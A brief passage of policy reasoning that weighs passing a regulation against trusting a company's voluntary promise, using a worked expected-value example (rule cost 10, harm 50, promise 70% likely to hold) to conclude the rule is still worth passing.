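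If a legislature relies on a promise that fails, the public may suffer the whole harm, and the time in which a law could have prevented it is lost. If the company would have kept its word, passing a rule wastes what the rule costs. The rule may also burden smaller competitors most and fix in law a safeguard that researchers later improve on. In the earlier example, the rule costs 10 and the harm is 50. If the promise is 70% likely to hold, the expected harm without the rule is 15, so the legislature should still pass it, even though seven times out of ten the company would have kept its promise anyway.
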